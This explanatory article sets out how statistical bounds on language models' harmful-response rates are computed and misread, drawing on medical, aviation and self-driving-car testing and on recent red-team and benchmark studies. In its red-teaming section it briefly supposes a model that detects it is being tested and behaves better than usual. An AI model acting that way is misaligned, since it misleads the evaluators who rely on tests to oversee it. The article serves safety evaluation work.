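# Statistical guarantees on harmful-response rates under a fixed prompt distribution

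## What a bound on the harm rate says

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test a new model for harmful responses before they release it. They cannot try every prompt, but if they pick prompts at random from some source, statistics gives an upper limit on how often the model responds harmfully to prompts from that source, including untested ones. Medicine has long used the same reasoning. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that a complication they have never seen in n patients may still have a probability as high as 3/n.

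Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from a month of user traffic, has a language model answer each one once, and finds no harmful response. The tester concludes, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.1% of such prompts get a harmful response (3/n again, with n = 3,000). That conclusion is correct, but most of its terms depend on choices the tester made.

### The harm rate and what it depends on

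Write x for a prompt and y for the model's response. The judge, J, is the person or classifier that labels each response harmful (1) or not harmful (0). The harm rate is then

p = P(J(x, y) = 1)

where x is a random draw from the prompt distribution D, and y is one response that the model generates to x. The prompt distribution is whatever random process supplies the test prompts. It could be a benchmark from which the tester picks questions at random, a program that writes prompts, or a sample of user traffic. Chance enters twice, because chatbots usually pick each word partly at random: the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. The harm rate averages over both the prompts and the responses.

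The choice of D can change p greatly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, reports how often GPT-5.4 produced sexual content that the company's rules disallow. The rate was about 0.11% of turns in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. It was 6.7%, some sixty times higher, on "Challenging Prompts", which OpenAI collects from cases where its models misbehaved. If someone quotes a harm rate without naming the prompts, readers can't tell which kind of prompts it describes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult benchmarks do not represent average traffic.

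"User traffic" also needs a precise definition. Williams and colleagues sampled from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, the programming interface (API), the coding agent Codex and any conversation with a file attached, and they note that their rates best describe this filtered traffic. The sampling method also affects D. Williams and colleagues drew user turns uniformly, which gives a conversation of fifty turns fifty times the weight of a conversation with one. Picking a conversation first and then one turn from it would produce a different D from the same logs.

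"The model" includes its settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, gave one model the same prompt many times. They saw no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0. The system prompt matters too. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without one. OpenAI turns off the product's safeguards around the model for its Astra benchmarks, so those scores describe the model without them.

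A bound on p is a bound on how often the judge would flag a response. If the judge misses half of the harmful responses, the bound leaves them out, however many prompts the tester adds. The bound also depends on the cutoff for harm. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a classifier that scores responses in five steps from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. A cutoff of 0.5 would have defined a different harm rate, one at least as high. The information given to the judge can matter too. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used an automatic judge to forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in real use. When they hid the models' written reasoning from the judge, the average error on misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor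 of 4.0, but the error for one category, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled.

### What "at random" requires

The usual assumption is that the draws are independent and identically distributed. "Identically distributed" means that every test prompt comes from the same D. "Independent" means that knowing some of the draws does not help predict the others, as with rolls of a die.

Prompts in real traffic are often related. Users rephrase a request after a refusal, and thousands of people ask about the same news story on the same day. The bound can still hold, because it requires only that the tester's draws from D be independent. If D is the month's log and the tester picks entries with a random number generator, the draws are independent even when the entries are related. Strictly, the same entry must be allowed to come up twice, but with 3,000 draws from millions of entries this makes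 no practical difference. Independence is no longer guaranteed if the tester instead takes the first 3,000 prompts of a Monday morning, or ten turns from each of 300 conversations.

Some methods need only a weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the items stays the same when their order is shuffled. Cards from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, since an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. Prompts that a tester picks at random from a fixed log without repeats are also exchangeable but not independent. A trend destroys exchangeability. For example, if the developer adds an image tool halfway through the month, the prompts that arrive later differ systematically from the earlier ones.

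### The limit and the confidence level

The tester's claim contains two percentages. The 0.1% is an upper limit on the model's harm rate, usually written ε. The 95% is the test's confidence level, written 1 − δ, which is how often the computed limit would hold over repeated tests of the same design. A random sample may contain so few harmful responses by chance that the computed limit falls below the true rate, and the probability of this is at most δ, here 5%. The full claim is that the harm rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample. Computer scientists call this a PAC bound, for "probably approximately correct".

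The tester can trade the limit on the harm rate against the confidence level without changing the model. If none of 3,000 responses is harmful, the limit is 0.1% at 95% confidence and about 0.15% at 99%.

Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic above a certain rate. With about 700,000 sampled turns and δ at 5%, that rate was roughly 0.003%. The calculation assumes independent draws, an audit that catches every new type occurring at least ten times in the sample, and no more than ten new types in all. Sheahan and Carroll arrive at the same 0.003% with only 100,000 conversations, noting that a sample of this size has a 95% chance of containing at least one event at that true rate. Williams and colleagues need about seven times as much data because they require ten occurrences of a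 type rather than one, and because they divide the 5% among ten possible types.

According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, "95% confidence" describes only how often such intervals would contain the true value over very many studies, and then only if all the assumptions behind them were correct. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model's harm rate is below 0.1%, though it is commonly misread that way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misreadings of confidence intervals in every population that researchers had studied, including highly experienced and educated people. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes the error to confusing what a researcher knows before seeing the data with what the researcher knows afterwards.

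Suppose a tester examines 100 models, each with a true harm rate slightly above 0.1%. About five of them will get through 3,000 prompts without a harmful response, and the tester will report an upper limit of 0.1% for those five, which is wrong. The other 95 or so will produce at least one harmful response, so the tester will report higher limits for them, and those limits will be correct. The procedure is right about 95% of the time, as intended, but in this batch it is wrong for every model that produced no harmful responses.

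To calculate the probability that a particular model's harm rate is below 0.1%, the tester also needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible harm rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, the probability is almost exactly 95%, but few people who have used a modern chatbot would choose that prior.

### One prompt, a random prompt, every prompt

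Nazeri and colleagues study how often a model responds harmfully when it answers the same prompt x repeatedly, which is the per-prompt harm probability, q(x). When q(x) is small but not zero, a single response will usually be harmless. Angell and colleagues tested several models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful response.

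The harm rate p is the average of q(x) over prompts from D, so a bound on p does not determine how the risk is spread across prompts. A harm rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful response, or that one prompt in a thousand always gets a harmful response and the rest never do. A test with one response per prompt cannot distinguish these cases, although a user who keeps sending the same prompt would quickly notice the difference. But if p is at most 0.1%, prompts that get a harmful response at least half the time can make up no more than 0.2% of D.

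D need not consist of ordinary prompts. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) define random processes that string harmful and related queries together into conversations. They draw independent conversations from each process and bound the probability that a judge finds a catastrophic response, such as instructions for a weapon, anywhere in the conversation. For the worst model, the lower limit on that probability reached 70%. Like the claim about a month of user traffic, this is a claim about a random draw from its own D.

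A claim about every prompt would be much stronger. It would have to bound the largest q(x), which random sampling cannot do. A prompt that D produces once in a billion draws will almost certainly not appear among 3,000, and it barely changes p even if the model always answers it harmfully. Wang and colleagues argue that in a large enough space of conversations, someone can find a catastrophic one for any language model, so checking whether one exists is no way to compare models. They therefore measure a probability instead. However, a bound on p offers no protection against someone who searches for such prompts, because that person is not drawing from D.

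### Small rates at scale

At a million prompts a day, a true harm rate of 0.1% still means about 1,000 harmful responses a day. GPT-5.4's measured rate is 0.11% for disallowed sexual content, which is only one category of harm.

Even much lower rates produce harmful responses when there are enough queries. Angell and colleagues take a harm rate p of one in a million and a volume n of a million queries a day, which gives one harmful response a day on average. If the queries are independent draws, the chance of at least one on any given day is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 63%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions every day. At a billion queries a day, a rate of one in a million produces about 1,000 harmful responses.

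A test of 3,000 prompts that finds no harmful responses is weak evidence about rates like these. A model with a true harm rate of 0.02% would pass it about 55% of the time, yet would give about 200 harmful responses a day at a million prompts a day. Far larger samples also have a detection limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of the company's own traffic-based method at about one in 200,000 messages, which is about five occurrences a day at a million messages a day. Whether five a day is tolerable depends on the harm. Jones and colleagues are concerned with cases where a single failure could be catastrophic, such as usable instructions for making chlorine gas, but a harm rate counts such a response the same as any other the judge marks with a 1.

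## Bounds from counting harmful responses

### When the test finds nothing

The 0.1% limit for 3,000 harmless responses comes from a short calculation. If the harm rate is p, a random prompt gets a harmless response with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all get harmless responses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A higher harm rate makes a clean test, one with no harmful responses, less likely. The tester keeps every harm rate that would produce a clean test at least 5% of the time and rules out the rest:

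(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05, so p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 3,000, the limit is 0.0998%. A model with a higher harm rate would produce at least one harmful response in more than 95% of such tests. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is close to 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The approximation is good even for small samples. At n = 20, it gives 15% and the exact formula gives 14%.

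Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4%, for a series of about 750 patients, to 12%, or roughly one in eight, for a series of about 25.

Some authors report about 3.7/n for the same clean test because they use a two-sided 95% interval, which has a lower limit as well as an upper one and divides the 5% chance of error equally between them. The upper limit then has to hold 97.5% of the time, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the formula, and ln 0.025 is about −3.7. Nazeri and colleagues use this form. For 3,000 clean responses, it gives 0.12% instead of 0.10%. Both figures are correct, but a tester who only wants to know whether the harm rate is too high doesn't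 need a lower limit and can assign the whole 5% to the upper one, provided they decide this before seeing the results.

### When the test finds a few

The same argument works after k harmful responses. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the general method in 1934, almost half a century before Hanley and Lippman-Hand's article. The upper limit is the harm rate at which a test would find k or fewer harmful responses exactly 5% of the time, so the tester solves this equation for p:

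Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summing over j = 0, 1, …, k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n responses are harmful. When k is zero, only (1 − p)ⁿ remains, and the solution is the zero-failure bound. For a test of 3,000 prompts the one-sided limits are:

| Harmful responses | Observed rate | 95% upper limit | Limit × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 4.7 |
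| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 7.8 |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% | 17 |

One harmful response raises the limit by more than half, but the test is still useful. The ratio of the limit to the observed rate falls as the count grows, from almost five after one harmful response to 1.7 after ten.

Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson interval "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation, so the probability that its limits hold is at least the stated confidence level, and often higher. For example, if a model's true harm rate is 0.05%, the upper limit from a 3,000-prompt test is never too low, because it is 0.10% even when the test finds no harmful responses.

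The formula assumes that the tester fixed n in advance. Nazeri and colleagues plotted the limits as they added responses and found that the limits jump whenever a harmful response appears, then fall again. A tester who stops when the limit falls below the target has more than a 5% chance of error.

### Choosing the sample size

Write U(k) for the Clopper–Pearson upper limit after k harmful responses. As a PAC bound, the result is

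P(p ≤ U(k)) ≥ 1 − δ

for any true harm rate p. To plan a test that supports a limit of ε if it comes back clean, the tester needs (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. Because 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), it is enough to take

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

For ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, this gives 2,996 prompts. The exact formula, ln δ / ln(1 − ε), gives 2,995. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the sample by only about 2.3, but lowering the limit on the harm rate tenfold takes ten times as many prompts.

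A test with the minimum sample also fails many acceptable models. A model with a true harm rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% target, gets through 2,995 prompts without a harmful response only 22% of the time. With about 17,000 prompts, the tester can allow up to ten harmful responses and still claim a limit of 0.1%. The same model then passes about three times in four, and a model over the limit still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

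That 5% applies to testing one model. If a developer tests 20 versions, all slightly over the limit, and releases whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the developer can divide δ by 20, which raises the sample to about 6,000 prompts per version. The number of prompts per version grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here

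Machine-learning researchers often bound an average with an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For n independent scores between 0 and 1 with observed average p̂, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ p̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

After 3,000 clean responses, the limit is 2.2%, about 20 times the exact limit. The tester would need about 1.5 million clean responses to reach 0.1% this way, because the error term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

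Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that the scores lie between 0 and 1, so its bound must hold even in the most variable case, in which half the responses are harmful. In that case, the average of 3,000 responses has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with about 0.06 points at a harm rate of 0.1%. The bound is therefore loose when harmful responses are rare. For example, if the harm rate were 2.2%, the chance of 3,000 harmless responses in a row would be less than one in 10²⁹, but Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that it is at most 5%.

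The inequality can be used with graded scores, such as a judge's rating of harm from 0 to 1, while Clopper–Pearson requires yes-or-no labels because it is based on the binomial distribution. When the labels are yes-or-no and harm is rare, a tester has no reason to prefer the inequality.

### What a prior adds

Suppose a Bayesian tester starts from a uniform prior, which treats every harm rate p as equally plausible. After n responses, none of them harmful, the tester's distribution for p is Beta(1, n + 1), whose density is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can then be 95% sure that p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), or about 3/(n + 1), which is almost identical to the rule of three.

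Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that the uniform prior is not neutral, because it puts half its weight on rates above 50%, and hardly anyone would consider such rates that likely for a drug's side effects. Other priors that statisticians regard as uninformative give quite different answers when a test finds no failures. The Jeffreys prior, for example, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives a limit of about 1.9/n, or 0.064% for 3,000 prompts. These priors would give nearly the same answer if the data contained many failures.

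Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior that reflects what the tester knows. Their example, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a new contrast agent for X-rays that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent causes serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's known risk. A prior centred on 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%, lowers the upper limit to 0.11% and gives an expected risk of 0.022%. The new agent then appears about seven times safer than the old one. But 167 patients given the old agent would also have had no serious reactions 78% of the time, so most of the new agent's apparent safety comes from the shape of the prior.

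They also warn that a high estimate is not always cautious. The newborn daughter of one of the three, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when calculated with the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, but 5.3% with the average rate from an informed prior. An AI developer could make the same mistake by comparing a new model's harmful-response rate with the upper limit for the old model's rate, since a high limit makes it easier for the new model to look no worse.

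*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when tests of self-driving cars produce few or no failures, the unjustified details of a full prior can lead to dangerously unsound conclusions. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a partial prior, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. The assessor then uses the least favourable of all the priors that fit this belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the least favourable prior depends on what the assessor wants to know, such as the expected failure rate or the confidence that the rate is under a limit.

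Suppose that before the test, a tester is 80% confident that a language model's harm rate is at most 0.01%, and wants to claim that it is at most 0.1%. The least favourable prior puts 80% of the probability at exactly 0.01% and the other 20% just above 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.01% gives no harmful responses to 3,000 prompts 74% of the time, and one just above 0.1% does so 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a clean test raises the tester's confidence in the 0.1% limit to about 98%. For the stricter claim that the rate is at most 0.01%, the least favourable prior puts the other 20% just above 0.01%, where a clean test is almost as likely as at 0.01%, so confidence in that claim stays at 80% however many clean responses the tester collects.

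### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Rare failures take a long time to count, a problem engineers faced long before chatbots. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight-control programs that are allowed at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. They treated the program as a black box that fails on each input with the same small probability, which is again the binomial model. At the maximum allowed rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one. A zero-failure bound at 95% confidence would take about three times as long.

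Extrapolating from past improvement can also require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to be safe enough, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Each fix also changes the program being tested. Similarly, a developer who retrains a language model after a harmful response cannot add the earlier clean responses to the new model's count, because a different model produced them.

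Redundancy does not reduce the testing required, because showing that the redundant parts fail together rarely enough takes as much testing as the original problem. If three teams write the same program separately, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system goes with the majority, the system's failure probability would be about three in a trillion, provided the failures were independent. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Similarly, multiplying a chatbot's harm rate by its safety filter's average miss rate is justified only if the filter catches that chatbot's harmful responses as reliably as it catches others.

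Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because prompts do not have to arrive in real time and a tester can run thousands in parallel. Butler and Finelli found that testing can be feasible for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. For example, a program that gets one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 1.3 years of testing. However, they also noted that checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than running the program, and for harmful responses the judge has to do that checking.

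*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) addressed the same limit. A Bayesian calculation shows that a clean record is weak evidence about a longer run of future responses. With a uniform prior on the harmful-response rate, the chance that the next m responses are all harmless, after n harmless ones, is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 harmless responses, the chance that the next 3,000 are all harmless is about 50%. For the next million, a day's traffic for a modest service, the chance is 0.3%.

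Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars, with miles in place of prompts. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough.

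Estimating a rate takes much more data than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years of driving. By the same formula, estimating a harm rate of 0.1% to within 20% takes about 96,000 prompts, while 3,000 can support an upper limit.

Some of this work now aims to gather evidence during use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which developers release cars in stages. Each stage is small enough that existing evidence gives adequate confidence that the cars will complete it without a failure, and safe driving in one stage supports making the next one larger. The early stages still expose people to a system whose rate of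 rare failures nobody has measured.

### How much a clean benchmark should change your mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, brings the same arithmetic to AI safety benchmarks. Kaur compares two hypotheses: the model has some elevated harm rate p, or it has a lower rate rp. In most of the examples r is 0.5, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. A clean test of n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by the likelihood ratio

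Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would give no harmful responses to 520 prompts 59% of the time, and one with a 0.05% rate would do so 77% of the time. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should give the higher one a probability of 44% after seeing no harmful responses. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the same result cuts the odds of the higher rate about fourteenfold.

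Kaur turns this into sample sizes for several levels of evidence, with r = 0.5:

| Purpose of the clean test | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a model at rate p under a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

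The choice of row depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds of the higher rate were O before the test, the developer should release only if Λ is at most 1/(L × O). With even odds and L = 100, the test result must reduce the odds of the higher rate by a factor of at least 100.

Kaur then examined eight published test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to elicit a harmful response from a model with a 1% harm rate at least 95% of the time. None is large enough to do this for a model with a 0.1% harm rate. Such a model would give no harmful responses on a test the size of StrongREJECT (313 prompts) 73% of the time.

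These figures depend only on the number of prompts, and two of the suites measure something other than harmful responses. XSTest's 250 safe prompts check whether a model refuses too often. SafetyBench's 2,100 items are multiple-choice questions, so a perfect score would put an upper limit on the rate of wrong answers. The 0.14% limit therefore describes a hypothetical harm test as large as SafetyBench.

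Comparing two models' harm rates is harder than bounding one model's. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's prompts, the chance is 23%. A developer can therefore have good evidence that a new model's harm rate is below 1% but almost no evidence that it is lower than the old model's.

Kaur also argues that, at a 1% harm rate, a clean run of AdvBench carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful response. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, because a model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts. A single harmful response counts against the model only when the higher of the two rates being compared is below about 0.27%. Whatever the rate, though, it proves that the model can produce such a response, a possibility that no clean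 test can rule out.

### Where counting stops helping

When a test is limited to N prompts, a clean result reveals little about very low harm rates. Kaur sets N at 100,000 and requires a clean result to at least halve the odds that a model has a given harm rate rather than half that rate. This puts the boundary at a harm rate of about 0.0014%. A model at that rate passes all 100,000 prompts 25% of the time, and a model with half the rate passes them all 50% of the time. At lower rates the two chances are closer together, so a clean result cannot halve the odds. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of harm, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has reliable figures for how often models provide it.

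The boundary depends on how many responses the tester samples. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 turns of ChatGPT traffic, and a sample that large would lower the boundary to about 0.0002%. The boundary also depends on plain sampling, in which the tester draws prompts and counts the harmful responses. Angell and colleagues estimate rare harm from fewer responses by steering the model towards harmful ones and correcting for the steering. Kaur acknowledges that a method of this general kind could move the boundary, and calls this possibility the most important open question about the result.

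Kaur extends the argument to red teaming, in which people or programs try to get harmful responses. The tester now needs to know how often the attack succeeds against an unsafe model, q₁, and how often it succeeds against an acceptably safe one, q₀. After n failed attacks, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failed attack cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a 0.1% harm rate. If both rates are 90%, a failed attack is no evidence either way. A good test therefore needs an attack that usually succeeds against unsafe models and usually fails against safe ones.

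One trial here is a whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial. A second trial starts over with a different expert or random seed and shares no information with the first.

Kaur's 90% and 10% are illustrations, and establishing real values would take a lot of work. The tester has to measure q₁ on a reference model known to be unsafe. Showing with 95% confidence that q₁ is at least 90% takes 29 successful campaigns in a row, by the zero-failure formula with success and failure swapped. Measuring q₀ requires models already known to be acceptable. If the model under test detects that the attack is a test and behaves better than usual, the q₁ from the reference model is too high, and a failed attack is weaker evidence than that q₁ implies. Counting campaigns without using q₁ and q₀ supports a much weaker conclusion. Five failures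 out of five show, with 95% confidence, only that the attack's success rate against this model is below about 45%.

### The assumption of independent trials

All these sample sizes assume independent trials, but benchmark prompts often come in families written from one template. A model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others, so each extra prompt adds less information. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. In one of Kaur's examples, families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 reduce the effective sample to 29% of its nominal size. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 150 independent prompts, and the limit after a clean run would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats the correction as a rule of thumb and recommends modeling the correlation itself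 for the final interval.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for a different kind of dependence, in which a program's chance of failing depends on whether it failed on the previous test. If half of all failures are immediately followed by another, failures cluster, and a series of tests with no failures becomes more likely at a given failure rate. The upper limit on the failure rate after n tests with no failures then roughly doubles, to 6/n.

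Neither correction is necessary when the tester draws prompts at random from D, gets one response to each in a fresh conversation, and makes a claim only about D. Families matter when the tester treats a ready-made set of 520 prompts as a sample of all the harmful requests someone could write.

Developers rarely publish enough to tell which case applies. Anthropic reported harmful results for four of 328 test prompts in its evaluation of Claude 2, and Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% from those numbers. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. The interval therefore describes how often a prompt gets flagged when the model answers it five times, and the harm rate for a single response remains unknown. None of the nine AI developer reports that Kaur reviewed gave the information about dependence needed to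 interpret the counts.

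## What counts as one trial

A limit of 3/n is correct only if n counts independent draws from the prompt distribution D, each with a correct label. The tester must also have chosen the model and the sample size without looking at the results. When a test breaks one of these conditions, the correct limit can be twice or even a hundred times the reported one.

### Many responses to few prompts

Suppose 0.1% of the prompts in D always get a harmful response and the rest never do. A tester draws 100 prompts and samples 100 responses to each. With probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, none of the 100 prompts is dangerous and all 10,000 responses are harmless. If the tester then uses n = 10,000, the reported upper limit is 0.03%, less than a third of the true harm rate. The limit therefore falls below the true rate about 90% of the time, when it should do so at most 5% of the time.

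The same 10,000 responses are worth more when they come from more prompts:

| Prompts × responses to each | Chance of missing every dangerous prompt | Correct 95% limit after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 90% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 37% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 × 1 | 0.005% | 0.03% |

If every prompt instead had the same 0.1% chance of a harmful response, all three designs would be equally good, and the 10,000 responses would be 10,000 trials. The tester doesn't know which case applies, so the limit has to hold in both. If a prompt has probability q of producing a harmful response, K responses to it are all harmless with probability (1 − q)ᴷ, which is never more than 1 − q. A random prompt therefore produces only harmless responses with probability at most 1 − p, and n random prompts all do so with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the zero-failure calculation again, with n as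 the number of prompts, so extra responses to the same prompts do not lower the limit without further assumptions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of randomness for tests that do find something. In the notation used here, the variance of the estimated harm rate is

Var(q)/n + E[q(1 − q)]/(nK)

The first term comes from the choice of prompts and shrinks only with more prompts. The second comes from randomness in each response, and sampling each prompt repeatedly reduces it. In Miller's example, where q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second response to each prompt cuts the variance by a third, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against computing a standard error from all nK responses pooled. The tester should first average the responses to each prompt, then treat each average as one observation.

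Repeated sampling is still the right design for studying q(x) itself, as Angell and colleagues did.

### APST: ninety prompts, a hundred times each

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, built a method (APST) on repeated sampling, modelled on the stress testing of electronics. Broadwater gave four models about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a public safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. A shallow test sampled three responses per prompt at temperature 0. The deep test sampled 100 per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the responses.

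Two of the models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B, looked almost equally safe in the shallow test, scoring 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. In the deep test at temperature 0, with 9,000 responses from each model, the judge labelled 1.3% of GPT-OSS's responses harmful and 5.4% of Gemma's. When failures also included incoherent responses and those that did not explicitly refuse a harmful request, the rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can hide large differences between models.

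Depth alone can't explain the contrast, though, so something else must have differed between the two tests. On the study's own scale (1 for a safe response, 0.5 for a missing refusal, 0 for anything else), Gemma's 9,000 responses average about 0.88. Taking only three responses per prompt makes the estimate of that average noisier, but the noise in 270 responses would rarely reach even half the gap between 0.88 and 0.978. Repeated sampling does reveal more prompts that fail occasionally, and for every model the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the deep test.

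Broadwater treats each response as an independent trial and calls this an approximation, since server conditions may link responses. The approximation is probably good for the failure rate on these 90 prompts, but it fails for new prompts. If all 9,000 responses had been harmless, the upper limit on the failure rate for new prompts drawn in the same way would have been about 3.3%, not 0.03%. Broadwater's error bars for the temperature comparison account for variation between prompts because they come from resampling whole prompts.

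### Related prompts

Templates cause the same problem in a milder form. Suppose a tester draws 100 templates at random from a large collection and fills in each one 30 ways to make 3,000 prompts. If the correlation within a template is 0.3, the survey correction divides 3,000 by 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7. The prompts provide roughly as much information as 309 independent ones, so the upper limit on the harmful-response rate after a test with no harmful responses rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

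Effects of this size occur in real benchmarks. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, compared with treating the questions as independent. The 9,622 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio of the two standard errors was 1.9 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.1 for RACE-H.

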